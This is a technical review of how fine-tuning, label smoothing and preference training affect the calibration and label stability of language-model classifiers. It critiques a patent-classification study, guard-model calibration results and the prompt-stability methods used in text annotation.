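The paper reports that calibration worsened in every language, which is true in general but not for every model. In Amharic, another language that the tuning data are unlikely to cover, ECE rose in six of nine combinations of model and dataset. It stayed at 0.072 for Mistral after OpenHermes tuning and fell slightly for Mistral and Llama after Tulu 3 tuning. Mistral's ECE also fell in Arabic, Bengali and Persian after OpenHermes tuning. In all four languages, the base Mistral model answered only 26–31% of questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

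Smoothing also made some results worse. When Huang and colleagues tuned Mistral on Alpaca, smoothing of 0.1 raised its ECE in Amharic from 0.144 to 0.204, and smoothing of 0.2 raised it to 0.321. In English, increasing the smoothing from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the same model's accuracy from 55.1% to 46.9%. The amount of smoothing therefore needs testing for each combination of model and data.

The MMLU-ProX results are harder to interpret. ECE rose in seven of nine combinations and fell for Mistral after Tulu 3 and OpenHermes tuning, from 0.150 to 0.129 and 0.132. However, these values can't be top-label ECE. The Llama base model answered 19.2% of the questions correctly, and its reported entropy of 0.391 implies an average confidence of at least 0.67, so its top-label ECE would be at least 0.47. The paper reports 0.143. The calculation probably covers all the options, most of which have small gaps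 between confidence and accuracy.

### Narrow or synthetic instruction data

Tuning on Alpaca gave Mistral and Llama a higher ECE than tuning on either of the other two datasets, both on English MMLU and on average across languages. Zhu and colleagues also found Alpaca the more harmful of their two datasets. Alpaca's synthetic answers alone don't seem to explain this, because OpenHermes is also synthetic and gave the lowest ECE of the three for Mistral and Llama on MMLU. For Gemma2-2B, however, OpenHermes gave the highest ECE.

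A narrow range of tasks or styles may matter more than who or what wrote the answers. The datasets differ in too many ways for these comparisons to show whether it does. A proper test would vary the range of tasks while keeping the amount and source of the data fixed.

### Training on what the model already knows

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that confidence keeps growing after accuracy stops improving. They studied instruction-format fine-tuning of models that were already instruction-tuned, so their results concern a later step than the experiments by Huang and colleagues. They sorted the OpenBookQA training questions into known and unknown by checking whether Llama3-8B could already answer them over several attempts, then fine-tuned the model on six training sets of equal size, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely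 known.

Calibration generally worsened as the share of known questions grew, and even a 20% share did some harm. Accuracy and confidence rose together during training on unknown questions, but with known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. Tests on other datasets showed the same pattern. After training on known questions, average confidence in these tests was above 85% for both right and wrong answers, so it was less useful for finding mistakes.

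This fits how cross-entropy behaves. On a known question, the model already has the right label, so training can do little except widen the score gap, whereas on an unknown question it first has to reduce confidence in a wrong answer. This difference may also explain why fine-tuning Flan-T5 on 50 film comments doubled its NLL, since the model could already classify nearly all such comments.

Removing known questions doesn't reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but worsened on OpenBookQA. They had more success applying label smoothing only to the known questions, which they identified during training by their low loss. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning of Llama3-8B with this selective smoothing.

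| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8 → 85.6 | 0.112 → 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.4 → 81.6 | 0.165 → 0.048 |
| Winogrande, small | 78.0 → 80.1 | 0.205 → 0.089 |
| Winogrande, medium | 84.5 → 84.5 | 0.148 → 0.041 |
| BoolQ | 90.1 → 90.2 | 0.095 → 0.020 |

BoolQ is the closest of these to text classification because the model answers yes or no to a question about a passage. After ordinary fine-tuning, 9.9% of its answers were wrong and its ECE was 0.095. Complete certainty in every answer would have given an ECE of 0.099, so the model must have been nearly certain of almost all its answers, including the wrong ones.

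Smoothing every item lowered accuracy in these experiments, but not in those by Huang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the unknown items, from which the model still has to learn the task. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its own messages is in a similar position, so selective smoothing may suit it better. However, none of these studies tested selective smoothing on labels such as "complaint" or "question".

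### What preference training adds

Preference training uses comparisons between replies instead of a single reference answer. In one common form, developers train a reward model to predict which of two replies people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher, often with the PPO algorithm. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

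*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared a Llama3-8B model and a Tulu 2 model before and after PPO or DPO training. The models answered commonsense questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The supervised versions gave a range of ratings, while the PPO and DPO versions mostly gave high ones. These ratings are stated confidence, not token probabilities.

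To find the cause, Leng and colleagues took pairs of identical replies and added a random confidence of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently scored the more confident version higher, even when the reply was bad. The team then retrained a reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on good replies, and the reverse on bad ones. On the same prompts, PPO with this reward model gave better-calibrated language models than PPO with the original. Since only the reward model differed, the original's bias toward confident replies must have caused part of the overconfidence.

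Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, put forward another cause, preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred reply far more strongly than people do. The DPO loss shows how this can happen. For a preferred reply *w* and a rejected reply *l*, it is

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(w) / π₀(w)) − ln(π(l) / π₀(l))])

where σ is the logistic function, π is the model's probability for a reply, π₀ is its probability before this training, and β controls how far the model may move. Suppose that 70% of people prefer *w*, that the model started with equal probabilities for both, and that β is 0.1. The loss is lowest when 0.1 × ln(π(w) / π(l)) equals ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. The preferred reply is then about 4,800 times as probable as the other and gets 99.98% of their combined probability, although three people in ten disagreed. If the data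 contain only one judgement per pair, the loss has no lowest point at all, just as with ordinary labels in supervised tuning.

Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter. They found an ECE of 0.142 to 0.201 in four models, but they had chosen these models for their poor calibration and left out the official Llama 3.1, which was decently calibrated. They also didn't vary the degree of collapse to see whether calibration changed with it. One of the four, Vicuna-7B, is weak evidence about preference training because they label it as preference-trained but describe only fine-tuning on conversations that users had shared.

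Huang and colleagues found that supervised tuning alone can distort letter probabilities, and Leng and colleagues found that preference training can further inflate stated confidence. How much each stage contributes varies with the model and the data. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a supervised version of Mistral 7B stayed fairly well calibrated, while Huang and colleagues got English ECEs from 0.071 to 0.234 by tuning the same base model on different instruction data.

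Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned their four models on the answers to 3,000 multiple-choice questions. With ordinary cross-entropy, this lowered ECE from 0.195 to 0.024 for the Llama model and from 0.201 to 0.065 for Mistral. The drop makes sense because both models had been getting more than a third of such questions wrong, often with high confidence, and cross-entropy penalises confident errors. Label smoothing lowered ECE only to 0.190 for Llama and 0.187 for Mistral. Of the four models, only OLMo 2 improved substantially with smoothing, from 0.156 to 0.101. Smoothing may therefore be better at preventing overconfidence during instruction tuning than at removing it after preference training.

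## Writing the label or adding a classification head: a test on patents

A shop with a few thousand labelled messages can train a model to write a label such as "complaint", or it can add a classification head to the same model and train that instead, so that no program has to parse an answer. Yousefiramandi and Cooney, of the information company Clarivate, compared the two methods on patents in a study released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. They recommend the head because it is about as accurate as writing the label, needs no prompt and gives calibrated probabilities. Their results support the claim about accuracy, but training the head sometimes failed completely, and they didn't measure the calibration of the models that write labels.

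### Two losses that nearly coincide

Both methods keep the model's original weights frozen, in a compressed 4-bit form, and train small LoRA matrices. This makes it possible to fine-tune models with several billion parameters on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. When each patent has one label, training the head minimises the NLL of the right class. When a patent can have several, the head gives each label *k* its own probability σ(zₖ), assigns every label above 0.5, and adds up the loss over the labels:

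multi-label loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ [yᵢₖ ln σ(zᵢₖ) + (1 − yᵢₖ) ln(1 − σ(zᵢₖ))]

Instruction-format fine-tuning has no separate scores for the classes. Its loss adds up over the tokens ℓ of the written label:

written-label loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ ln p(ℓᵢₜ | prompt, earlier label tokens)

Yousefiramandi and Cooney argue that the head's loss aims at calibrated class probabilities and the written-label loss only at likely tokens. The difference is smaller than that suggests. If the label is a single letter, the written-label loss splits into two parts:

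−ln p(right letter) = −ln p(right letter, given that the answer is a permitted letter) − ln p(any permitted letter)

Suppose the model gives the right letter a probability of 0.60, the other permitted letters 0.15 together, and everything else 0.25. The loss is 0.51, of which 0.22 comes from confusing the right letter with the others and 0.29 from the chance of writing something that isn't a label. A classification head with the same relative scores would have a loss of exactly 0.22. The 0.29 shrinks towards zero as the model learns to answer with a permitted letter. From then on, both methods minimise nearly the same quantity, and both can go on raising confidence after the label is right. So the losses alone give little reason to expect a head to be better calibrated.

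### Accuracy on patents and news

The first dataset, Clarivate's own CLV, contains 2,252 patents on data storage and networking, each with one of five labels, and 400 of them form the test set. Clarivate's licence does not allow redistribution, so outsiders can't repeat this half of the study. The other dataset comes from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). It has 533 test texts and 14 labels, and a patent can have any number of labels. The label list includes vision devices such as smart eyewear and retinal prostheses, but elsewhere the paper describes the classes as broad fields such as chemistry and electrical engineering, so it is unclear which labels the models learned.

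The score is micro-F1, which pools all the decisions:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the labels correctly assigned, FP counts those wrongly assigned, and FN counts those missed. When every text has exactly one label, each mistake adds one FP and one FN, so micro-F1 equals accuracy.

The table compares the two methods on the same five models. It gives two scores for the classification head, one with LoRA matrices of rank 8 and one with rank 16. The rank is the width of the added matrices.

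| Model | CLV, head | CLV, written label | WIPO, head | WIPO, written label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832, 0.828 | 0.823 | 0.779, 0.797 | 0.785 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.824, 0.847 | 0.770 | 0.783, 0.787 | 0.784 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.601, 0.604 | 0.800 | 0.592, 0.602 | 0.762 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.860, 0.849 | 0.828 | 0.785, 0.779 | 0.805 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.759, 0.826 | 0.853 | 0.768, 0.772 | 0.819 |

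On CLV, the best classification head and the best written-label model differ by about three patents out of 400. The head did better than written labels for Gemma and both Llama base models, but worse for Mistral and much worse for the Llama instruct model. On WIPO, written labels did better in eight of the ten comparisons.

Results were similar in a check on AG News, which has four news topics and 7,600 test articles. Apart from one failed run, all scores were between 0.913 and 0.929. The head again scored slightly higher for Gemma and the Llama base models and slightly lower for Mistral. Yousefiramandi and Cooney say this confirms the head's advantage on single-label tasks, but they also note that neither method won consistently, which describes the results better.

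Much smaller classifiers did just as well on the patents. ModernBERT, with 149 million parameters, scored 0.852 on CLV and 0.806 on WIPO. It labelled about 90 texts per second, compared with about two for the Llama-3.2-3B head. Prompting models without training them on the task did worse. Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, scored 0.823 on CLV and 0.752 on WIPO with five examples in the prompt, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored only 0.21 and 0.17 with no examples.

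### What the significance tests can rule out

For a formal comparison, Yousefiramandi and Cooney used McNemar's test, which looks only at the texts that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the head alone is right on 30 patents and the written-label model alone on 22. The test statistic is

(30 − 22)² / (30 + 22) = 1.23

which gives a p-value of about 0.27, so a difference of this size could easily be chance. The actual p-values were 0.24 on CLV and 0.51 on WIPO.

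These results don't prove that the two methods perform equally well. The 95% interval for the head's advantage in F1 runs from −0.010 to +0.050 on CLV and from −0.003 to +0.047 on WIPO, so the head could still be better by 0.04 on either dataset. The tests also compared a Llama model with a classification head to Mistral models that wrote labels, so they can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

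A more serious limit is that the tests account for the choice of test patents but not for random variation between training runs. The head in these tests came from a repeat of the earlier training, with the same model and rank. It scored 0.858 on WIPO, while the original scored 0.785. Retraining changed the result by seven points, more than the full width of the interval for the difference between the methods. The written-label model would have been clearly ahead of the original run.

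The two methods also differed in training. The team trained the classification head for up to 20 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on validation texts. They trained the written-label models for five passes, and the listed settings don't include a similar selection step.

### Where the difference in parameters comes from

Yousefiramandi and Cooney stress that the classification-head version needs far fewer trained parameters. For Llama-3.2-3B, they trained 12.2 million parameters with the head and 97.3 million with written labels. But they used LoRA rank 8 for the former and rank 64 for the latter, and the number of LoRA parameters is proportional to the rank, so the difference in rank accounts for almost all of the gap. A linear head for five classes adds only about 15,000 weights.

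They conclude that writing the label is competitive with adding a classification head on WIPO only when at least 100 million parameters are trained. One of their results contradicts this. With 32 million trained parameters, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.81 on WIPO, slightly above the best head in the main comparison. But gpt-oss-20b is a much larger model, so its score doesn't show that a small model could compete with so few trained parameters. Testing written labels at rank 8 or 16 on the same five models would answer that question, but the paper reports no such test.

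### The same model with three verbalizers

The clearest evidence that the written-label method is unstable comes from a test of the answer format. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained Mistral-7B v0.3 with three verbalizers, once for each dataset.

| Verbalizer | CLV | WIPO |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.753 | 0.262 |
| Full label names | 0.785 | 0.277 |
| JSON-style list | 0.850 | 0.838 |

On CLV, the choice between letters and a JSON-style list changed the number of correctly classified patents by 39 out of 400. On WIPO, the classifier was usable with only one of the two.

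The parser probably explains much of the WIPO gap. A patent in WIPO may need several labels, and only the JSON format has an obvious way to list them. With the other formats, the model often wrote a single label, or a comma-separated list that the strict parser rejected. The team scored every unparseable answer as wrong, so a model that wrote "A, C" for a patent with exactly those labels would have received no credit. A more tolerant parser might have recovered many of these answers, though not the labels the model left out.

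The CLV result is harder to explain this way, because each patent there has one label. Yousefiramandi and Cooney also write that their software let the models produce only permitted labels. If that applied here, every answer on CLV could be parsed, and the ten-point spread must come from the labels the models chose. They don't report how many answers failed to parse, which would show whether parsing failures contributed to the spread.

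Chance may also have contributed to the differences, since each format was trained only once. The prompt described for CLV asks for a letter followed by the label's name. Mistral scored 0.853 in the main results, but 0.753 with the letter format in the verbalizer test. Either the main result came from another format, or two training runs of the same set-up differed by as much as the best and worst verbalizers did.

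This kind of instability is also easier to manage than a zero-shot classifier's sensitivity to wording. A shop chooses its verbalizer before training, can compare a few on labelled validation messages, and then keeps the format fixed. Yousefiramandi and Cooney add that small changes in prompt phrasing made their written-label models less reliable, but they report no measurements of this effect.

### Training runs that failed

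With Llama-3.2-3B, the classification head, which has no verbalizer, failed to converge in one of four training runs on CLV and three of four on WIPO. Yousefiramandi and Cooney, who define failure to converge as an F1 below 0.5, still call the head highly reliable and stable on multi-label tasks. The failed models predicted labels almost at random, gave every patent the same common label, or gave no label. The Mistral models that wrote labels converged in all eight runs.

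If both methods were equally likely to fail, all four failures would occur with the classification head about 4% of the time. This suggests that the head is more prone to failure, but the two methods also used different models, ranks and training schedules. The written-label runs may not have been independent either, because one column in the list of settings gives them a fixed seed of 42, although the caption assigns that seed to the head.

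Other heads also failed. On AG News, a rank-8 head on Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.239, roughly chance for four topics, while the rank-16 version scored 0.920. The Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct head scored about 0.60 on both patent datasets at both ranks. Yousefiramandi and Cooney also call this a failure to converge, although it is above their threshold. The same instruct model scored 0.800 and 0.762 when it wrote its labels.

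One experiment in the study seems to contradict the high failure rate. The team again trained Llama-3.2-3B at rank 8 with four seeds, this time to compare ways of summarising a text for the head. They report no failures with the hidden state of the last token, the method used everywhere else, and scores of 0.853 ± 0.011 on CLV and 0.866 ± 0.005 on WIPO. The spread is so small that the 0.785 in the main results is very unlikely to be ordinary variation. An undocumented change between the batches of runs is more likely, and it may also explain the failures.

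Yousefiramandi and Cooney advise training at least six times and reporting only the runs that converge. This is sensible advice for building a classifier, because a failed run is obvious on validation data and wastes only computing time. Even if three runs in four failed, six attempts would produce at least one working model 82% of the time. But the practice makes comparisons between methods misleading, because it removes one method's worst results before calculating its average and spread.

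### Ten seeds on twelve tasks

A broader study suggests that such failures depend heavily on the training recipe. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Bui, Savova and Wang, 2025) extends an experiment that Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) ran with five seeds on RoBERTa-large. The published version uses ten seeds and adds Llama-3.2-3B, the base model used in the patent study, with LoRA. Its training script puts a classification head on the model.

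The table shows mean accuracy and its standard deviation over the ten seeds, followed by consistency. Consistency is the share of test items that received the same label in two runs, averaged over all pairs of runs. All figures are percentages or percentage points. RTE appears twice because it is in both GLUE and SuperGLUE, the two task collections used.

| Task | RoBERTa-large: accuracy | Consistency | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy | Consistency |
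|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 95.59 ± 0.55 | 96.83 | 96.78 ± 0.27 | 98.32 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.05 ± 7.35 | 86.79 | 72.49 ± 1.62 | 81.10 |
| MultiRC (is this answer correct?) | 76.46 ± 13.30 | 74.63 | 80.14 ± 0.57 | 86.73 |
| RTE in GLUE (inference) | 85.02 ± 1.48 | 91.09 | 85.92 ± 3.34 | 88.80 |
| RTE in SuperGLUE (inference) | 72.89 ± 16.67 | 70.05 | 68.66 ± 2.77 | 71.69 |

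The BoolQ result for RoBERTa shows that results from only five seeds can be misleading. With five seeds, Zhou and colleagues had found a standard deviation of 0.24 points and a consistency of 94.78%. With ten, the standard deviation is 7.35 points and the consistency is 86.79%. A single failed run could explain the change. About 62% of the BoolQ answers are "yes", so a model that always predicts "yes" gets 62% right. Nine runs at 85.4% and one at 62% would average 83.1%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points.

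The two RTE rows contain the same texts, but RoBERTa's standard deviation was 1.48 points in one and 16.67 in the other. The difference must come from how the team prepared the data and trained the model. Since failed runs don't depend only on the model or dataset, someone who sees them can try a different learning rate or training schedule before giving up on the classification head.

The Llama head had a smaller spread in accuracy than RoBERTa on ten of the twelve tasks, and nothing in its results resembles the collapse on WIPO. None of these tasks has 14 optional labels, though. Bui and colleagues suggest that LoRA helps because it changes so few weights, but the two setups also use different models, so the comparison can't isolate LoRA's effect.

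Individual labels remained much less stable than accuracy. On MultiRC, the Llama head's accuracy varied by only about half a point, but two runs disagreed on 13% of the items. On BoolQ they disagreed on 19%. A company that retrains its classifier every month would see many messages change category even if accuracy hardly changed. The patent study doesn't compare individual labels between runs, so it can't show whether writing the label or adding a head gives more consistent labels across runs.

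### Calibration of the head alone

Yousefiramandi and Cooney measured calibration for only one trained model, the Llama-3.2-3B head with its first seed. Its ECE was 0.094 on CLV and 0.017 on WIPO, and its Brier scores were 0.232 and 0.019. They conclude that a company can use the head's confidence directly, for instance by accepting labels above 0.9 and sending those below 0.7 to a person, but that written-label models would first need a correction. They report no calibration measure for any written-label model, so their claim that those models need a correction is untested.

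The model that writes labels also produces probabilities that can be tested. An experimenter could compare the probabilities it assigns to the permitted answers, as in zero-shot classification. On CLV, this would take five calculations per patent.

The head is only moderately well calibrated on CLV, with an ECE of 0.094. It mislabelled 14% of the patents in the main results and 12.7% in the repeated run, so complete certainty in every label would have given an ECE of 0.14 or 0.127. The measured ECE is at least two thirds of that. Some of it may be sampling noise, since there were only 400 texts in 15 bins, but if most of it is overconfidence, the head is closer to complete certainty than to good calibration.

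The Brier score points the same way. A value of 0.232 fits the version that sums the squared errors over all five classes. Consider a classifier with accuracy *a* that gives every label it chooses the same confidence, *a*, and splits the rest evenly among the other four. Its score would be

Brier = 1 − a² − (1 − a)² / 4

This is 0.256 at an accuracy of 86.0% and 0.234 at 87.3%. The head did modestly better than this or hardly better at all, depending on which run produced its probabilities. Its confidence may therefore be of limited use for identifying doubtful patents. To justify accepting labels with confidence above 0.9, the team would have to report how many of those labels were right.

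The low ECE on WIPO comes largely from easy decisions, as Yousefiramandi and Cooney acknowledge. Most of the 14 labels don't apply to a given patent. If patents had one label each on average, a useless model that gave every label a probability of zero would have an ECE of only 0.07. The 0.017 on WIPO is lower, but it is not comparable with the 0.094 on CLV.

A rough comparison with another study shows no sign that the head improves calibration. Wang, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B to write its answers to BoolQ questions and found an ECE of 0.095, almost the same as the head's 0.094 on CLV. The tasks and models differ, so this comparison can't replace a direct test.

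### The source cited for poor calibration

Yousefiramandi and Cooney cite *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* by Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) to support their view of classifiers that write the label. They cite it once for calibration and stability problems in general, once for these problems in instruction-tuned classifiers, and once for fragile formats and parsing. The paper measures none of these.

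Ghosh and colleagues studied how broad instruction tuning affects open-ended answers. They tuned base models from the LLaMA-2 family, Mistral and Phi-1.5 on general instruction data such as Alpaca, and on a medical dataset. They mainly compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. GPT-4 Turbo rated the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and four people with doctorates checked replies for invented facts.

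LoRA mostly changed how sentences began and left the rest close to what the base model would have written. Full fine-tuning changed the wording throughout and made the answers less accurate. The table gives the average factuality ratings for LLaMA-2 7B.

| Instruction data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 3.42 | 2.07 |
| LIMA, 1,000 long answers | 2.94 | 2.32 |
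| Dolly, 15,000 examples | 3.02 | 2.38 |
| Tulu 2 mixture, 326,000 examples | 3.72 | 3.35 |

Ghosh and colleagues traced many of the errors to patterns copied from the instruction data. A model trained on LIMA's long answers also wrote long answers, and invented facts when it lacked enough real ones to fill them. A fully fine-tuned model named the Cheshire Cat as the smallest breed of dog, apparently because its training data included a list of famous cartoon cats. The human checkers linked 87% of the invented phrases from fully fine-tuned models to training examples about similar concepts, compared with 13.9% for LoRA.

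The paper does not measure calibration in the main text or the appendices. It reports no ECE or Brier score and does not compare confidence with accuracy. It analyses token probabilities only to see how far a tuned model has moved from its base model, which doesn't show calibration because a model that has moved far can be better or worse calibrated.

The paper doesn't test classification either. The word "classification" appears only as the name of a category in the Dolly training data. Ghosh and colleagues evaluate only free-form answers, partly because earlier work had found language models unreliable on multiple-choice questions. They also warn against applying their findings to fine-tuning in general and note that training for a specific task may work differently.

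The closest thing to a stability test is a handful of reworded questions in an appendix. The model named the Cheshire Cat every time it was asked about the smallest dog in three different ways, but it gave three different answers when the question about who created Superman was reworded. The experimenters chose these questions because the model had already got them wrong, so we can't tell from the results how often rewording changes an answer.

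The harms that Ghosh and colleagues found apply mainly to full fine-tuning, while nearly all the written-label models in the patent study used LoRA. The experiments by Li and colleagues on Flan-T5 and by Wang, Shi and colleagues on Llama3-8B give better evidence that such models can be overconfident, but neither team trained a classification head for comparison.

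## What the faults cost in moderation and research

A company that classifies messages automatically usually accepts the labels above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to an employee for review. Suppose a model labels 10,000 messages with a confidence of 0.95, and the company accepts all of them without review. If the confidence is calibrated, 500 of the labels are wrong, but if only 85% of them are right, 1,500 are wrong.

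Overconfidence can also make a sensible calculation give the wrong answer. Suppose that checking a label costs $1 and a wrong label costs the company $10. Checking saves money when the chance of an error is above 10%, so the company checks only labels with confidence below 0.90. It leaves the 10,000 labels with a confidence of 0.95 unchecked because it expects their errors to cost $5,000, half the cost of checking them all. The errors actually cost $15,000, so checking every label would have been cheaper.

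Unstable labels make this harder to notice. If a company measures its error rate under one prompt and then rewords the prompt, the set of accepted labels changes, and the old error rate may no longer apply.

### Guard models for chatbots

Companies that run chatbots often use guard models, which classify users' messages and the chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe. Developers make these models by instruction-format fine-tuning, with label words such as "safe" and "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets and computed confidence from the rescaled probabilities of the two label words.

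The table shows average ECE before and after temperature scaling. Six models can classify users' messages, and all nine can classify replies.

| Guard model | Users' messages | Chatbot's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.285 → 0.263 | 0.227 → 0.194 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 0.229 → 0.222 | 0.232 → 0.205 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.161 → 0.161 | 0.240 → 0.220 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 0.227 → 0.228 | 0.261 → 0.242 |
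| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 0.220 → 0.217 | 0.194 → 0.189 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 → 0.140 | 0.188 → 0.183 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | 0.280 → 0.262 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 0.178 → 0.146 |
| MD-Judge | – | 0.114 → 0.145 |

No model had an average ECE below 0.11, and ECE varied widely between datasets. Llama-Guard's ECE was 0.090 on OpenAI's moderation data and 0.296 on messages from Nvidia's Aegis project, so a company can't assume that a published figure applies to its own users.

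Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident, although they exempt both Aegis models and MD-Judge in their appendix. Overconfidence also doesn't seem to fully explain Llama-Guard3's calibration error on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to an online chatbot. The model missed half of the 362 harmful messages and flagged 5% of the 2,491 safe ones. About 11% of its labels were wrong, so overconfidence can add at most 0.11 to its expected calibration error (ECE), which was 0.145. Either the model was underconfident on some messages, or the error rates and the ECE come from different ways of reading its answers.

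The same error rates show why using one threshold for both labels is risky. Llama-Guard3 was right about 93% of the time when it labelled a ToxicChat message safe, but only 59% of the time when it labelled one unsafe. These figures also depend on the share of messages that are harmful, which was 13% in ToxicChat. If that share were 1% in a company's traffic and the model's error rates stayed the same, fewer than one in ten "unsafe" labels would be right.

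Temperature scaling helped only a little, partly because Liu and colleagues fitted it on a single small dataset, XSTest, and applied the result everywhere. For the three Llama-Guard models, they also fitted it on 100 labelled texts of the same kind as the test data, WildGuardMix. On users' messages, this lowered Llama-Guard's ECE from 0.286 to 0.199, which is still large, while fitting on XSTest's 450 labelled texts lowered it only to 0.260.

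Contextual calibration, which corrects for label bias, was less predictable. It slightly lowered average ECE on users' messages for five of the six models but raised WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.241. On replies, it worsened calibration for seven of the nine models and almost tripled MD-Judge's ECE.

Adjusting the probabilities would not remove the cause of some mistakes. Liu and colleagues replaced the chatbot's reply with a blank space and had the Llama-Guard models classify it. A blank reply is harmless whatever the user wrote, but Llama-Guard3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after a safe message and only 16% after an unsafe one, so its classification evidently depended on the user's message as well.

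### When a new prompt looks like a trend

Researchers who label texts with a language model often care less about individual labels than about proportions, such as the share of news articles that mention crime. Two error rates determine how far the measured share is from the true one. Sensitivity is the proportion of relevant texts that the model finds, and specificity is the proportion of irrelevant texts that it correctly leaves out:

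measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose that 10% of articles mention crime and the model finds 80% of them. Rewording the prompt leaves sensitivity unchanged but lowers specificity from 95% to 90%.

| Specificity | Crime articles found | False alarms | Measured share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 93.5% |
| 90% | 8.0% | 9.0% | 17.0% | 89.0% |

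Accuracy falls by only 4.5 points, but the measured share of crime articles rises by more than a third. A team that used the old prompt for last year's articles and the new one for this year's would report an increase that never happened. With 1,000 articles from each year, the difference would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.005).

Keeping the prompt fixed removes this false trend but not the underlying error. If 10% of one newspaper's articles and 20% of another's mention crime, the model with 95% specificity measures 12.5% and 20%, so a real difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 7.5. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which mainly weaken the associations researchers find, from systematic errors, which shift averages in one direction.

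*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can badly bias a statistical analysis if its errors are related to what the researchers are studying. Suppose researchers are comparing crime coverage in two newspapers, and 10% of the articles in each mention crime. The model labels 95% of each newspaper's articles correctly, but all its errors are false alarms for one newspaper and misses for the other. The researchers would measure 15% and 5%, and an accuracy table would not reveal the error because accuracy is the same for both newspapers.

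### Scoring the stability of a prompt

A research team can test for unstable labels before it has any true labels to compare them with. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, adapted a method that social scientists use to check whether human coders agree. They treat each run of the prompt as a coder and compute Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does:

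α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Barrie and colleagues advise investigating any prompt with an alpha below 0.8. Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, this standard is stricter for rare categories. If two wordings of a prompt produce the same label for 95% of articles and each labels half of them as crime, alpha is 0.90. If each labels only 10% as crime, alpha falls to 0.72, because chance alone would produce agreement on 82% of the articles.

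The tests covered twelve classification tasks on six datasets, mainly with GPT-3.5. One score came from running the same prompt 30 times on up to 500 texts. The other came from rewording the prompt. A paraphrasing model wrote ten versions at each of 25 settings, which moved the wording further and further from the original. The answer-format instruction stayed the same throughout.

Repeated runs of the same prompt mostly scored above 0.8 for stability. Rewording the prompt had a larger effect, and on some tasks the score dropped quickly even with mild paraphrases. The least stable tasks included judging the tone of news articles and predicting people's votes from profiles that left out their party and ideology. A newer OpenAI model was more stable on most of these tasks, but not on vote prediction, possibly because rewording a prompt can't supply the information missing from the profiles.

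The strongest paraphrases garble the instructions, so low scores at those settings are weak evidence about prompts that a researcher would actually use. The scores for mild paraphrases are more informative. A parsing problem also affected the scores on survey answers, because GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote "This text is about the environment" instead of the required number. Alpha rose considerably once Barrie and colleagues removed such outputs.

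The method is cheap enough for routine use. All the tests cost about $158, and running them on a 2% sample of the data, for about $3, showed the same basic trends for most datasets. However, the score can't measure accuracy, and neither can the sensitivity measure of Errica and colleagues.

### Labels that flip when the options move

In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) borrowed other checks from survey research, where people sometimes choose the first acceptable option without thinking. Li had the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters sort 816 biomedical papers by main contribution: a new finding, a technical advance or an interesting hypothesis. Experts had already classified the papers, 79% of them as new findings.

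Li tested versions of the prompt that gave the options different letters, listed them in another order with their letters unchanged, or asked what was *not* the paper's main contribution. Depending on the change, between 10.5% and 25.4% of the 8B model's labels flipped. The larger models were steadier, but even the 405B model changed more than 5% of its labels on average. Labels in the rarest category, interesting hypotheses, generally flipped most.

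To see whether the flips mattered, Li used the labels to test whether technical advances receive fewer citations than new findings. The table shows the estimated effect on the logarithm of citations, with the p-value in brackets.

| Prompt | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.060 (0.615) | −0.446 (0.009) | −0.189 (0.196) |
| Options under different letters | −0.322 (0.010) | −0.268 (0.076) | −0.127 (0.346) |
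| Reversed question | −1.206 (0.005) | −0.071 (0.690) | 0.038 (0.793) |

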